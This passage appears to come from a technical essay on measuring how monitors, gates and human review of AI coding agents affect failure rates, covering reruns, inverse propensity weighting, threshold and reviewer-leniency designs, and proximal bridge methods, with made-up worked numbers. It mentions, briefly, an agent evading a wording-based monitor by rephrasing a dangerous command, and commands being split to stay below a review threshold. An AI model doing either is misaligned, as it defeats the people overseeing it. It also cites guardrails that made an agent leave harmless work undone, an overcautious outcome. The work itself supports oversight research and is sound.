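2. Run both monitors over the same ungated episodes, each up to its first block. Episodes that neither monitor blocks end as logged under both, so they don't affect the ranking.
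3. For each monitor, draw a random sample of all the episodes it would block, and rerun each one from the first block with that monitor in force.
4. Estimate each monitor's total as

failures with the gate = failures in episodes it never blocks + blocked episodes × share of reruns that end in damage.

5. Do the same for unfinished tasks, then compare the total costs.

Unfinished tasks can be a large part of the downside of a monitor's interventions. *AgentGuard* (2026) compared 300 runs of a coding agent with learned guardrails to runs without guardrails. In 55 of the 300, the guardrails led the agent to leave harmless, feasible work undone.

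To compare two monitors at any threshold, the company needs saved states only from the steps where either monitor's score reaches a new high. Zhao and colleagues show that a gate with a threshold can first block only at a step whose score is higher than all earlier scores in the episode. In their four-step example, the third score is the highest, so the last step can never be the first one blocked. If both monitors first block the same action, one rerun can serve both until their decisions differ.

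Suppose the company in the running example compares monitors A and B on its 8,000 unreviewed episodes. Each monitor would block 400 episodes, and in those that failed, the block would always come before the damage. The company reruns 100 of the 400 episodes for each monitor. All numbers are made up.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes blocked | 192 of 240 (80%) | 144 of 240 (60%) |
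| Harmless episodes blocked | 208 of 7,760 (2.7%) | 256 of 7,760 (3.3%) |
| Reruns that end in damage | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Estimated failures with the gate | 48 + 400 × 0.30 = 168 | 96 + 400 × 0.05 = 116 |

B would leave 52 fewer failures than A, even though A looks better on both measures when judged by the log alone. This could happen if A detects dangerous commands by their wording, while B checks which system a command would change. The agent could then get past A, but not B, by rephrasing the command.

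The standard error of the difference is

400 × √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 20 failures,

so the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about 12 to 92. A hundred reruns per monitor are enough here because the monitors differ so much in what happens after a block. If 10% of A's reruns had ended in damage, A would have been ahead by 28 failures, but the interval would have included zero.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend the simpler test of running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. This works when the outcome is common, as failed tasks are. At the 3% failure rate in this example, 50 episodes without a gate would contain only one or two failures, too few for a useful comparison. Reruns avoid this problem by focusing on the episodes where a monitor would act.

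The comparison also tolerates some restoration error. If restored agents cause damage 3 percentage points less often than live agents after either monitor's blocks, both totals are 12 failures too low and B's lead stays the same. The errors would not cancel if A had blocked 800 episodes and B had blocked 400.

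## Reweighting past episodes in which oversight was sometimes used

Reruns need saved states, which many companies don't have. A company can still estimate the effect of review from its log if the rule in use at the time sometimes led to a review and sometimes didn't. Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one rule to estimate how a proposed rule would perform. Its basic form gives some logged episodes more weight than others, so that the log resembles what the proposed rule would have produced.

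### Weighting a single decision

In the running example, engineers reviewed 60% of production steps and 10% of staging steps. Each reviewed staging episode is one of about ten similar episodes, so it should count ten times in an estimate of what would happen if engineers reviewed everything. Each reviewed production episode should count 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times.

To see why this works, let X be the recorded circumstances of an episode (here, the target) and e(X) the probability of review in those circumstances. Take the average of R × Y / e(X) over all episodes with the same X. Unreviewed episodes contribute zero. Reviewed ones make up a share e(X) of the total, and their outcome is Y(1), so the average is

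e(X) × E[Y(1) | X] / e(X) = E[Y(1) | X].

Averaging over all circumstances gives what the failure rate would have been if engineers had reviewed every episode. This method is called importance sampling or inverse propensity weighting. If past episodes in circumstances X were reviewed with probability e(X), and a proposed rule would review them with probability e′(X), the weight is e′(X)/e(X) for reviewed episodes and (1 − e′(X))/(1 − e(X)) for unreviewed ones.

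With the numbers from the example:

- everything reviewed: (15/0.6 + 5/0.1) / 10,000 = 75 / 10,000 = 0.75%;
- nothing reviewed: (80/0.4 + 160/0.9) / 10,000 ≈ 378 / 10,000 = 3.78%.

Review therefore lowers the failure rate by about 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 3.7), while the raw comparison, which ignored the difference in risk between targets, gave 2.0. Reviewing everything would lower the failure rate by 1.85 points from the 2.6% in the log.

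The calculation depends on two conditions. The first, overlap, means that every decision the proposed rule can make was sometimes made under the logged rule in similar circumstances. Without overlap, e(X) is zero for some episodes and the formula divides by zero. The second, no hidden confounding, means that among episodes with the same recorded circumstances, whether a review took place is unrelated to how the episode would have ended with or without one. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, warn that this second condition almost always fails when nobody knows exactly how the logged decisions were made. Their warning covers automated systems at technology companies, which often act on information that nobody logs.

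The running example may also violate this condition, since the 87.5% gap between reviewed and unreviewed production steps looked too large for review alone to explain. Weighting by target can't correct for this, because both groups are production steps. If the reviewed steps were safer to begin with, or if engineers would tire from reviewing every step, the 0.75% estimate is too low.

### How few episodes carry the estimate

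The five staging failures contribute 50 of the 75 weighted failures, or two thirds of the estimate. One more staging failure would have raised the estimate from 0.75% to 0.85%, while one more production failure would have added less than 0.02 percentage points.

The effective sample size measures this loss of information. For weights w it is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which here gives 10,000² / (1,200 × 1.67² + 800 × 10²) ≈ 1,200. The 2,000 reviewed episodes are about as informative as 1,200 equally weighted ones. The standard error is 0.23 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.2%.

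A proposal closer to the logged rule is much easier to evaluate. Suppose the company wants to review every production step and leave the staging rule unchanged. Staging episodes then keep a weight of 1, and the estimate is (15/0.6 + 165) / 10,000 = 1.9%, with an effective sample size of about 8,800.

But a large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used logged answers from one language model to predict how others would score on 4,961 prompts. Adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still picked the better of two models only 47% of the time. Adjusting the weights couldn't make up for the fact that the logged model had rarely given the kind of answer that the other models typically gave.

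Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error. Suppose some type of episode makes up a share α of what the proposed rule would produce, but only a share β of the n logged episodes. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within that type, then

standard error ≥ σ × α / √(βn).

Under universal review, reviewed staging episodes would make up 80% of all episodes, but they are only 8% of the log. σ is about 0.079. The limit is 0.22 points, so nearly all of the 0.23-point standard error comes from the shortage of reviewed staging steps, and only reviewing more staging steps would reduce it much.

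### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of weighting, an analyst could predict each episode's outcome from its recorded circumstances. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. Let m(X) be the predicted probability of failure with review. The estimate is the average over all episodes of

m(X) + R / e(X) × (Y − m(X)).

The first part applies the prediction to every step, and the second uses the reviewed steps to correct its errors. Suppose an analyst predicts that a flat 1% of steps would fail if reviewed. That implies 12 failures in the reviewed production steps and 8 in the reviewed staging steps, but 15 and 5 occurred. The correction is (3/0.6 − 3/0.1) / 10,000 = −0.25 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 0.75%.

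The estimate is also right if the predictions are right but the review probabilities are wrong. The table shows what happens if the analyst assumes that engineers reviewed 20% of steps regardless of target.

| | Correct review probabilities | 20% for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 1% predicted for every step | 0.75% | 1.00% |

If both parts are wrong, the result is the raw failure rate again. They also rely on the same recorded circumstances, so the method does not protect against an unrecorded confounder.

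An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single log. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated a programme of home visits to families over 16 periods, with 500 families per log. With correct probabilities and wrong predictions, the doubly robust estimate had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.8. With correct predictions and wrong probabilities, the average error was close to zero, but the typical error was 6.4, almost as large as the 7.9 with both wrong. A company has only one log, so it should focus on getting the review probabilities right.

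Good predictions add little precision when failures are rare. In the running example, even perfect knowledge of the failure rate for each target would leave the standard error at 0.23 points, because knowing that staging has a 0.6% failure rate barely helps predict which steps will fail.

### Episodes with many decisions

Most agents take many steps, and the oversight rule makes a decision at each one. The probability of a whole episode is a product of three kinds of factors: the agent's probability of proposing each action, the oversight rule's probability of each decision, and the environment's probability of each response. If the agent doesn't anticipate the new rule, only the oversight factors change. Everything else cancels when one divides the episode's probability under the proposed rule by its probability under the logged one. With Dₜ for the oversight decision at step t and Hₜ for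 the recorded history before it, the weight is

w = π′(D₁ | H₁)/π(D₁ | H₁) × … × π′(D_T | H_T)/π(D_T | H_T),

where π is the logged rule, π′ the proposed one and T the number of steps. The average of w × Y estimates the failure rate under the proposed rule. Overlap and the absence of hidden confounders now have to hold at every step.

The cancellation makes an oversight rule much easier to evaluate than a new agent. A new agent changes the probability of every piece of text, and *OTROPE* (2026) notes that small differences between these probabilities multiply into unreliable weights. Providers often don't disclose the probabilities, either. Liu, Xiong and colleagues had them for the logged model in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), and tried to rank agents on question answering, web shopping and two text-based simulations. The weights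 spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The average correlation between the estimated and true rankings was −0.61 for importance sampling and −0.15 for doubly robust estimation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

An oversight decision has only a few options, but its weights also grow with the number of steps. Suppose engineers reviewed each step with probability 0.6 in 10,000 episodes of ten steps, and the proposed rule reviews every step. An episode counts only if engineers happened to review all ten steps, so the effective sample size falls to 10,000 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 60. If the proposed rule only raises the probability of review to 0.7, the effective sample size is about 6,650.

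Rawat illustrates the effect on an estimate with a simulated operator who decided at random whether to keep or replace an engine. The proposed policy prescribed one choice at each step, and only one of twelve logged runs matched it at all four steps. That run received a weight of 16 and the others received zero, so the estimated value of 2.97 came entirely from that run. The true value was 2.05. The variance of the weights grew from 3 for two-step runs to 1,023 for ten-step runs.

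If the log shows when damage occurred, an analyst can leave out later decisions, because they can't have caused it. In a version of the home-visit simulation with 2,000 families, applying this idea to each period's outcome reduced the typical error from 1.56 to 0.60, and doubly robust estimation reduced it to 0.37. Another approach weights each step by how much more often its state would occur under the proposed rule, instead of multiplying over the whole history. At 64 steps, the variance of these weights was about 6, compared with 5.8 billion for the full product. But this approach requires the log to record the complete state, which agents' logs rarely do.

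### Gates that leave no overlap

A gate that always acts the same way on the same score has review probabilities of only 0 and 1. If a gate blocks every command with a score above 0.80 and the company wants to raise the threshold to 0.90, the log has no episodes to reweight, because no command with a score between 0.80 and 0.90 ever ran. Replay can evaluate a stricter stopping gate without overlap only because it assigns the declared stop value to the episodes that gate would stop.

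The average weight can reveal missing overlap. If the probabilities are correct, it should be about 1 over the whole log. But if 5% of episodes involve database commands that nobody ever reviewed, the weights for universal review average only about 0.95. Analysts often rescale weights to average exactly 1, which makes the estimate less variable but hides the shortfall.

Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful when review depended partly on chance, for example on who was on duty or whether a random check selected the episode. A company can also introduce this randomness deliberately.

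### When nobody sees what a refused action would have done

When a reviewer refuses a command, nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe the same difficulty in bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*, where a judge must release a defendant to find out whether they would fail to appear.

Selective labels are a problem when someone wants to know which refusals were correct, or to replace the reviewers with a monitor. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made small loans. If a model rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right, but if it approved someone the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no record. Selective labels don't undermine the comparison of reviewed and unreviewed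 episodes, because refusals are part of what review does.

The resulting uncertainty equals the share of cases that the human refused but the proposed system would allow. Suppose engineers refused 300 of the 2,000 steps they reviewed, and a monitor would have allowed 90 of those 300. Between 0 and 90 of those steps could have done damage, a range of 4.5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of only 1.0% in reviewed episodes.

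At the failure rates of the unreviewed episodes, the 2,000 reviewed steps would have caused about 138 failures without review. They caused 20. If review works only through refusals and there are no hidden confounders, at least 118 of the 300 refusals averted a failure, though the log doesn't show which ones.

This reasoning fails for commands that engineers always refuse. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when nothing relevant is hidden, and proposes using the experts' agreement instead. One could label a command as harmful if different engineers consistently refuse it. That seems reasonable for deleting a production database, but it would also mislabel a harmless command that engineers consistently refuse by mistake.

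Two groups of human reviewers can be compared without knowing what any refused command would have done. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) shows this for people randomly assigned to decide with or without an AI system's advice. Suppose engineers without advice refuse 5% of all commands and allow another 4% that are harmful, while engineers with advice refuse 8% and allow 2% that are harmful. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of harmful commands, so advice raises correct refusals by 2 percentage points. Total refusals rise by 3 points, so the other point must be false alarms. A monitor deciding alone can't be assessed as exactly, because it may allow commands that both groups refused.

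Allowed actions can also lack labels, because nobody checks most of them. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a Pinterest system that sends some images to human reviewers and passes the rest automatically. Reviewers check a random sample of the passed images, and the system logs each image's probability of being checked, which is used to weight the results. Suppose reviewers find 100 bad images among those sent to them and 2 more in a 1% sample of the rest. Those 2 represent about 200, so the system missed about two thirds of the bad images. Without weighting, the estimated share missed would be about 2%.

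Gao and colleagues used weights to estimate a miss rate of 13.2% for a system that passed 42% of the unclear cases. The same calculation would work for commands that a monitor allowed. But a reviewer can judge an image even if the system did not pass it, while a refused command never produced a result to judge.

### Episodes on either side of a threshold

A fixed threshold rules out weighting but allows a different comparison. Suppose a monitor sends every command with a score of at least 0.80 to an engineer. Commands that score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably about equally dangerous, but an engineer reviews only the second. Palomba and colleagues apply this idea, known as a regression discontinuity design, to systems that defer to a human. With s for the score and c for the threshold, the effect of deferral at the threshold is

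E[Y | s just above c] − E[Y | s just below c].

Suppose commands are reviewed only if their risk score is above a threshold, and 25 of 500 commands just below it end in damage (5%), compared with 10 of 500 just above it (2%). Review then lowers the failure rate by about 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.3. Even this narrow comparison slightly understates the benefit because the commands with higher scores are riskier, so analysts usually fit a line on each side and compare the two lines at the threshold.

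Hidden confounders don't bias this estimate as long as they change smoothly with the score. The estimate fails if something else changes abruptly at the threshold, for example if commands above it also run with fewer permissions. It can also fail if developers learn the threshold and split up commands to stay below it. Palomba and colleagues note that data can disprove the smoothness assumption but can't confirm it.

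The result applies only to episodes close to the threshold. It can help in deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold slightly, but is little help in judging the effect of review on a command with a score of 0.99, where review may matter most. The method also requires a lot of data. In tests on four real datasets, Palomba and colleagues found many effects that were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small.

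### Strict and lenient reviewers

Differences between reviewers provide another comparison. Suppose a rota assigns commands to two engineers effectively at random, and each reviews 1,000. The strict engineer refuses 120 and the lenient one refuses 40. Ten of the strict engineer's episodes end in damage, compared with 26 of the lenient engineer's. The 80 additional refusals prevented 16 failures, so the estimated effect of a refusal is

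(10 − 26) / (120 − 40) = −0.20.

About one in five of these refusals averted a failure, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 35%. The estimate applies to commands that the strict engineer would refuse and the lenient one would allow. It does not cover commands that both would refuse, which probably include the most dangerous ones, or commands that both would allow.

This design also works when engineers act on information missing from the log, because the rota doesn't depend on that information. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains the design's assumptions using patent examiners. Assignment must be random, at least among the people who could have received the case. If different engineers work nights and weekends, an analyst should compare only those on the same shift. The reviewer must also affect the outcome only through the refusal. A strict engineer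 who also writes helpful advice to the agent would break this assumption.

The standard version also assumes that the strict engineer would refuse everything the lenient one would. That is doubtful if reviewers differ in skill as well as strictness. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency. When there are many reviewers, it is enough to assume that, for each command, those who would refuse it are stricter on average than those who would allow it. Evidence from panels of judges, who decide the same case together, suggests that violations are common but cause little bias.

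The usual calculation has another problem when there are many reviewers who each see few commands. If an engineer reviews ten commands, refusing one raises that engineer's measured strictness by 10 percentage points. The measure then partly reflects how dangerous that command was, which brings back the bias that random assignment was supposed to remove. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend leaving each command out when calculating the strictness of the engineer who reviewed it.

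## Using earlier and later observations in place of a hidden state

An analyst who has no threshold or rota to exploit may still be able to correct for a hidden confounder if it left traces in the log. Suppose nobody recorded an outage. Alerts from the hour before and error rates at the time both point to it, though each is sometimes wrong. In a POMDP, the model of hidden states introduced at the start, such traces are incomplete observations of the true state, and under certain conditions two of them are enough to replace that state in the analysis.

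### Where the hidden part enters an agent's log

The agent's own choices usually cause no difficulty. A language model computes probabilities for its next action from its context, then samples an action from those probabilities. If the log contains the full context, nothing outside the log can have made the agent more likely to choose a particular action. Many logs omit part of the context, and if the user's request is missing, an analyst may not know what the agent was reacting to.

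A person's decision to intervene is more of a problem because it can depend on facts that are missing from the log but affect how much damage a command can do. For example, an engineer may check a command because a colleague has just mentioned an outage, or skip the check because last night's backup worked.

This leads to two statistical problems. In an unconfounded POMDP, the state is hidden but the logged rule depends only on recorded observations, as with a monitor that reads the agent's transcript. Importance sampling is then right on average, though very imprecise over many steps. In a confounded POMDP, the logged rule depends on the hidden state, and importance sampling can be wrong no matter how many episodes there are. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) gives an example with six hidden states and two possible observations.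 With suitable rewards, importance sampling estimates the value of a proposed rule at about 0.84, the same as the logged rule's, when the proposed rule's true value is about 0.13.

### Two noisy signals for one hidden fact

A made-up example, separate from the running one, shows how the correction works. A company has 10,000 episodes, half of them on risky tasks. Engineers can tell which tasks are risky, but the log doesn't record it. They review 80% of the risky tasks and 20% of the others. With review, 10% of risky tasks and 2% of the others end in damage. If engineers reviewed everything, the failure rate would be 6.0%. The raw failure rate among reviewed episodes is 8.4%, because 80% of those are risky.

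The log has two signals. The earlier one shows whether alerts went off in the hour before the task, and the later one shows whether error rates were high when the agent proposed its command. Each matches the true state 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The reviewed episodes look like this:

| Earlier signal | Reviewed episodes | Later signal says "risky" | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
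| Risky | 3,700 | 3,250 (87.8%) | 362 (9.78%) |
| Not risky | 1,300 | 450 (34.6%) | 58 (4.46%) |
| All | 5,000 | 3,700 (74.0%) | 420 (8.40%) |

Over all 10,000 episodes, reviewed or not, the later signal says "risky" 50% of the time. The analyst looks for weights on the first two rows that bring the reviewed episodes to the same percentage:

0.878 × w₁ + 0.346 × w₀ = 0.5

w₁ + w₀ = 1.

The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.289 and w₀ ≈ 0.711. Applied to the failure rates, these weights give

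0.289 × 9.78% + 0.711 × 4.46% ≈ 6.0%,

which is the true value. The later signal depends only on the hidden state, so if the weighted episodes show it as often as the whole log does, they must also contain the right share of risky tasks. The same calculation on unreviewed episodes gives the failure rate without review.

The analyst could instead treat the signals as ordinary recorded circumstances and reweight by them, as in the previous section. This gives 7.1% with the earlier signal alone and 6.6% with both. Reweighting corrects only part of the bias because each group still mixes risky and harmless tasks, and engineers reviewed more of the risky ones.

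The correction relies on errors in the two signals being independent. If the later signal copies the earlier one in half of all episodes, perhaps because both come from the same monitoring tool, the estimate rises to 6.7%. If it always copies the earlier one, it adds no information and the estimate returns to 7.1%.

### Weak signals

The correction also becomes unstable when the signals are only weakly related to the hidden state. The two percentages in the equations, 87.8% and 34.6%, would then be closer together. Their difference is the determinant of the two-by-two matrix that the analyst has to invert, so if they were equal, the equations would have no unique solution.

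| Each signal is right | Difference between the percentages | Weights | 95% interval for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 53.2 points | 0.29 and 0.71 | 5.2% to 6.8% |
| 75% | 17.6 points | −0.20 and 1.20 | 4.6% to 7.4% |
| 60% | 2.6 points | −1.75 and 2.75 | 1.6% to 10.4% |

These intervals are for 10,000 episodes. The negative weights are correct, but they make the estimate a difference between two large numbers. If the signals are right 60% of the time, an error of one percentage point in the first percentage changes the estimate from 6.0% to 4.9%. If they are right 90% of the time, the same error changes it by only 0.03 percentage points.

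The last interval in the table is probably too narrow, because the usual formula assumes a precise estimate of the difference. At 55% accuracy, the difference is 0.6 points and its sampling error is about 1.4, so an analyst can't tell from the log whether the difference is positive or negative. Before looking at the outcomes, the analyst should check that the earlier signal clearly predicts the later one among reviewed episodes.

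### Episodes with several decisions

With more than one step, the previous observation can act as the earlier signal and the current observation as the later one. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this recovers the performance of a proposed rule in a confounded POMDP. Let Oₜ be the observation and Dₜ the oversight decision at step t, with small letters for particular values. From the log, the analyst estimates P(Oₜ | dₜ, Oₜ₋₁), a table with a row for each possible current observation and a column for each possible previous one. The weight matrix for step t is

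Mₜ = P(Oₜ | dₜ, Oₜ₋₁)⁻¹ × P(Oₜ, oₜ₋₁ | dₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₂).

The failure rate under the proposed rule π′ is a sum over all possible sequences of observations and decisions:

Σ π′(d₀ | h₀) × … × π′(d_T | h_T) × P(Y = 1, o_T | d_T, O_T₋₁) × M_T × … × M₀,

where hₜ is the recorded history up to the decision at step t. For the first step, M₀ = P(O₀ | d₀, O₋₁)⁻¹ × P(O₀), so the log needs one extra observation from before the episode starts. In the one-step example, M₀ is simply the pair of weights 0.289 and 0.711.

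The theorem requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and every table that the formula inverts must be invertible. With two states and two observations, the previous observation must change the probability of the current one, whatever the overseer decides. This condition fails if the hidden state is drawn independently at each step, because yesterday's alerts give no information about today's outage.

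The sum also grows quickly. With ten kinds of observation, two possible decisions and ten steps, it has 20¹⁰ terms, or about 10 trillion.

The theorem also assumes that the logged rule depends only on the hidden state, but in human review the engineer also reads the command, which is in the log. Tennenholtz and colleagues add a second model, the decoupled POMDP, which separates a recorded state, such as the command and its target, from a hidden state, such as the outage, and lets the logged rule depend on both. The hidden state produces its own signals, and the analyst solves a separate set of equations for each recorded state. The matrices then need only one row and column per hidden state, and the analyst can choose the signal values that make them easiest to invert.

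This version was tested on simulated medical decisions in which a doctor's mood and impression of the patient were hidden. In a typical environment, the estimate stayed accurate as the hidden factors' influence grew, while importance sampling became increasingly biased and eventually ranked the worse treatment policy higher. But the test used 10 million four-step episodes, and the recorded state, the hidden state and the signal could each take only four values. In another environment, chosen to show the method's weaknesses, some matrices were nearly impossible to invert and the estimates varied widely.

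### Bridge functions

Counting how often each observation follows another doesn't work when observations are continuous or very varied. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shi, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) replaces the tables of counts with bridge functions. A value bridge assigns a number to each value of the later signal, so that their average within each hidden state equals that state's failure rate.

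In the example, the value bridge is 11% when the later signal is "risky" and 1% otherwise. Among risky tasks, the signal is right 90% of the time, so the bridge averages 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%. Among the other tasks, it averages 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. Both averages match the true failure rates with review. Each signal value occurs in half of all episodes, so the overall estimate is (11% + 1%)/2 = 6%.

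An analyst can't check these averages directly, because the hidden state isn't in the log. But with W for the later signal, Z for the earlier one and R = 1 for review, the analyst can solve

E[h(W) | Z, R = 1] = E[Y | Z, R = 1]

for the bridge h. Here this means finding two numbers that reproduce the failure rates of 9.78% and 4.46% in the table. A bridge value isn't itself a failure rate. With signals that are right only 60% of the time, the two values would be 26% and −14%.

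A second bridge, the weight bridge, depends on the earlier signal and replaces the unknown review probabilities. Its values in the example are 0.78 and 5.47. They average 1.25 among reviewed risky tasks and 5 among the other reviewed tasks, which are the weights 1/0.8 and 1/0.2 that importance sampling would use if the state were known. Weighting the 362 failures by 0.78 and the 58 failures by 5.47 again gives about 600 failures in 10,000 episodes. Shi and colleagues combine the two bridges into a doubly robust estimate, which is correct if either bridge is correct.

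For longer episodes, the value bridge at each step has to equal the outcome of that step plus the bridge value at the next step, on average. The analyst fits it with a minimax method. For a candidate bridge g, let the error be the amount by which this equation is off in an episode. The method looks for

min over g, max over f: average(error of g × f(earlier observation)) − λ × average(f²).

The function f captures any pattern in the errors that the earlier observation can still predict, and g is fitted to minimize that pattern. The constant λ stabilizes the fit. The bridge g can be a neural network, but Shi and colleagues recommend simpler functions for f, because the inner maximum then has an exact solution.

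The test used 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each from a toy problem with two states, two observations and two actions. The true value of the proposed policy was 4.94, the bridge estimate was 5.01, and an estimate that treated the observation as the state was 7.0. When the confounding ran the other way, the three values were 5.03, 5.07 and 3.0. Without confounding, all three were about 5.

The bridge equation can have a solution in the log even when no bridge to the hidden state exists. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 risky tasks take place during an outage. Both signals read "risky" for these tasks as often as for the other risky tasks. Engineers are busy, so they review only 20% of the outage tasks, and 30% of those reviewed end in damage. Everything else stays the same. Universal review would now give a failure rate of 8.0%, but the two-signal method gives 6.6%. The raw rate, 9.1%, happens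 to be closer. The method fails because two-valued signals can't represent three hidden states. The analyst can't detect this from the equations, which still have a solution with reasonable-looking bridge values of 0.9% and 12.3%.

### Long episodes and long memories

Even without confounding, a hidden state makes long episodes hard to evaluate, because an analyst who uses the entire history as the state must again multiply weights over every step. *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) uses later observations to avoid this. An analyst who knew the true state could learn a value for each state. The paper's future-dependent value function instead assigns a number to the next few observations and actions, chosen so that its average in each hidden state equals that state's value. Earlier observations play the role of Z in the equation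 that determines this function.

Using several future observations helps because three screens of output in a row might reveal an outage that a single screen would not. But the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps included. Uehara and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, after adding noise to the observations. With 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, it had a lower mean squared error than both importance sampling and a method that ignored the hidden state.

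Their method works for rules that use the current observation or a few recent ones, and it assumes that the logged rule doesn't depend on the hidden state. It would suit a monitor that scores each command from its text and the last few steps, but not an engineer who knows about an outage that isn't in the log. Uehara and colleagues point out that the confounded methods don't apply when the logged rule also uses the observation. Decisions at real approval prompts depend on both the observation and the hidden state, so the decoupled model is the better starting point.

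*On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that the original error bound for these functions can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, though this growth is not explicit in the bound. It can come from other terms, one of which depends on inverting a table of possible futures. That term can be on the order of a million with ten kinds of observation, two possible decisions and ten steps left, if futures are spread fairly evenly over all possibilities.

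The bound grows only moderately with episode length under two conditions. The first, outcome coverage, requires the rest of a logged episode to reveal enough about the current hidden state. One can measure this by how often someone guessing the state from later events would confuse one state with another. The second, belief coverage, requires the logged histories to lead to sufficiently varied beliefs about the state, including those that would be typical under the proposed rule.

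Rules with a long memory are even harder to evaluate. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, prove that no method that checks what the proposed rule would do only on logged histories can evaluate every history-dependent rule from a reasonable amount of data, even without confounding. A long episode has so many possible histories that most never occur in the log. Fitting a model of the whole environment can solve this, because the analyst can then run the proposed rule on simulated histories. Zhang and Jiang prove that this works if the logged rule had no memory or if each observation gives enough information about the hidden state. They suspect that it doesn't work when neither condition holds, but the question is open.

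Many agent deployments probably fall into this last case. A monitor may read the whole transcript, an engineer remembers earlier requests, and a single line of terminal output contains little information about an outage. An analyst can at least run a monitor on thousands of simulated transcripts, which would be impractical with engineers.

### Newer estimators

Fitting a model doesn't by itself remove confounding. If engineers reviewed commands mainly during outages, a simulator trained on the log may predict that review makes damage more likely. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) therefore applies the two-signal approach when estimating rewards. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2026) uses one set of bridge functions for outcomes and another for how observations change from step to step. Together,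 the two sets can be used to evaluate a history-dependent rule if the bridge functions exist and the recorded history is informative enough.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's main contribution is a better use of limited data. An earlier method split the log into two parts, one for estimating intermediate quantities and one for fitting the bridges. They split it into several parts and rotate the roles, so that they use every episode for both tasks. Errors in the intermediate estimates still carry over into the fitted bridges, and Venkatesh and Malikopoulos leave a correction to future work.

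*On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) extends the doubly robust approach to medical treatment plans with several stages. With categorical data, the method still requires full-rank matrices, the same kind of condition that fails when signals are weak. Existing bridge estimators also need complex tuning and retraining for every new dataset. *ProximalFM* (2026) addresses this by training in advance and reusing the result. This could make bridge methods much easier for a company to try, but the signals must still be informative.

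### How well agent logs fit

Most observations in an agent's log are text, and hardly any two are identical. An analyst could ask a language model to sort them into a few categories, such as whether or not the output suggests a system under strain. Tennenholtz and colleagues similarly propose that software could infer a doctor's mood from written notes. The categories must preserve the text's information about the hidden state. Using the same model to label both the earlier and later observations is also risky, because it may make the same mistake in both.

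Users' behavior also changes over time, which violates the assumption in Uehara and colleagues' main analysis that histories, states and futures have the same distribution throughout the log. Claude Code users let the agent run with automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Estimating a separate bridge for each month or level of experience would help, but would leave less data for each bridge.

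Rare failures make only the last step harder, because the weights 0.289 and 0.711 come entirely from the signals and the outcome isn't used until that step. Even so, if failure rates in the example were a tenth as high, the true rate would be 0.60% and the interval would run from about 0.3% to 0.9%. That interval includes the raw rate of 0.84%, so 10,000 episodes would not clearly show that the correction was needed.

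The greatest danger is probably that the reviewer can see the later signal. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) distinguishes between treatment-inducing proxies, which correspond to the earlier signal, and outcome-inducing proxies, which correspond to the later one. Only the earlier signal is allowed to influence whether a review takes place. Suppose the later signal is an alert on the engineer's screen that raises the probability of review by 50 percentage points, while the overall review rates stay at 80% for risky tasks and 20% for the others. The two-signal method then gives 4.2% instead of the correct 6.0%. This error is almost as large as that of the raw rate, but in the opposite direction.

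Using the alert as the earlier signal instead may solve this, but only if the alert affects the outcome in no other way. An engineer who sees a red warning may also read the command more carefully and refuse it more often, which would break that condition too.

For the later signal, a company could use data that engineers never saw and that review couldn't have changed. Customer complaints filed the next day might work, if they concern problems that began before the agent proposed its command. With three or more such signals, the analyst can repeat the estimate with different pairs. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one signal breaks the assumptions. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because all the signals could fail to reflect the same hidden state.

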